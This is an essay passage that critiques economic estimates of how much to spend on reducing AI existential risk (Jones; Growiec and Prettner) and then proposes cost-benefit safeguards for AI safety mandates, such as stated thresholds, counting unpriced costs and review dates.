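In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the value of preventing a death to the risk that AI kills everyone. He first calculates that, at $10 million per death prevented, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending roughly 5% of GDP a year if the spending removed the whole risk.

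His model allows for spending that removes only part of it. The risk that remains is

(1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × (1 − ξ)^(s × T),

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, s is the share of GDP spent each year and T is the number of years before the danger arrives. ξ is the share of the removable risk that one full year's GDP would eliminate. In the main case, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both 50% and T is ten years. Jones chose a low risk on purpose. In a survey of AI researchers that he cites, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. He also gives no value to future generations.

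| Assumptions | Best spending according to Jones, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Some value on future generations | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, mostly because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. With risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

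These percentages look too high on Jones's own assumptions. He calculates that removing all the removable risk in the main case would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would total 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk. The March 2025 version of the model appears to compare the risk reduction from ten years of spending with the cost of one year.

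A simpler calculation supports the same conclusion. Spending a full year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person. In the main case, it would lower the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 per person at $10 million per death. If the risk were 5%, the same spending would lower it by 1.25 percentage points, which is worth $125,000 per person, more than the cost.

The result also depends heavily on ξ, whose value is a guess. In Jones's formula, the first billion dollars does hardly more good than the hundredth billion. In practice, the first billion could do much more, because researchers can try the most promising ideas first.

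Break-even analysis avoids guessing ξ. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered everyone's chance of dying by at least 0.085 percentage points, about a twelfth of a 1% risk. Nobody has shown that safety spending could achieve this, but the claim that it could is much weaker than the ones in the table.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similarly large figure by a different method. It finds that a government acting for everyone's benefit would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even at the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But the paper compares a risky future with one in which the payment makes AI completely safe, so the 10% is the value of complete safety, which no known practice can provide.

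In Gilson's (2026) article for Stanford's business school, Jones says he can't give an exact figure for the right amount to spend. He also leaves open who should pay. He thinks AI companies impose large costs on others, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research.

### Whether "unpriced" can excuse any mandate

Anyone who wants a mandate can claim that its unpriced benefits are large enough. If B's practice needs $21 million in unpriced benefits, a supporter can say that avoiding a catastrophe is worth more than that, and would say the same if it needed $210 million. In its draft guidelines on cost-benefit analysis, OMB told agencies not to use unquantified effects as "trump cards", especially when the measured benefits strongly favoured another option. Kenkel made a related objection to the 2023 draft of Circular A-4, arguing that its treatment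 of unpriced benefits departed from standard practice.

The objection is correct that calling a benefit "unpriced" proves nothing by itself. But a test that ignored such benefits unless the priced ones exceeded the costs would be just as easy to abuse. The Center for Effective Government's *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis* complained that OMB's wording could be read as setting this test. A's practice would fail it by $1 million, however much good its other effects did. An agency could also make a regulation fail by declining to price benefits it knows how to price.

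A better safeguard is to make supporters state, before the vote, the threshold and the particular benefit that is supposed to meet it. Opponents can test a claim like "This practice must prevent at least one death every ten years" against accident reports and expert estimates, which they can't do with "This practice makes AI safer." Stating the threshold also makes expensive mandates easier to spot, since supporters of B's practice would have to defend a claim 21 times as large as the one for A's.

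Supporters should also count unpriced costs. An audit that delays a medical model by a month may harm patients as well as reduce the developer's revenue. If the harm to patients were valued at $2 million a year, A's threshold would rise from $1 million to $3 million.

Legislators also have to add up the benefits claimed for different mandates. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.15% and each of ten mandates is said to lower it by 0.1 percentage points, the claimed reductions total 1 percentage point, so most of the promised benefit can't exist. Legislators should place a similar value on preventing a death across policies. If a legislature rejects a road safety measure that costs $8 million per death prevented, then requires an AI practice that costs $30 million per death prevented, it should explain the difference to the public.

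A review date makes it harder to keep a mandate based on an unchecked claim. The law should define success in advance, as researchers do before a trial. A review might find that a practice stopped thefts of model weights, but it can't show what stopping them is worth. Legislators should keep the original threshold for success unless they openly defend a new one. Otherwise, supporters could respond to disappointing results by raising the value they place on each theft prevented.
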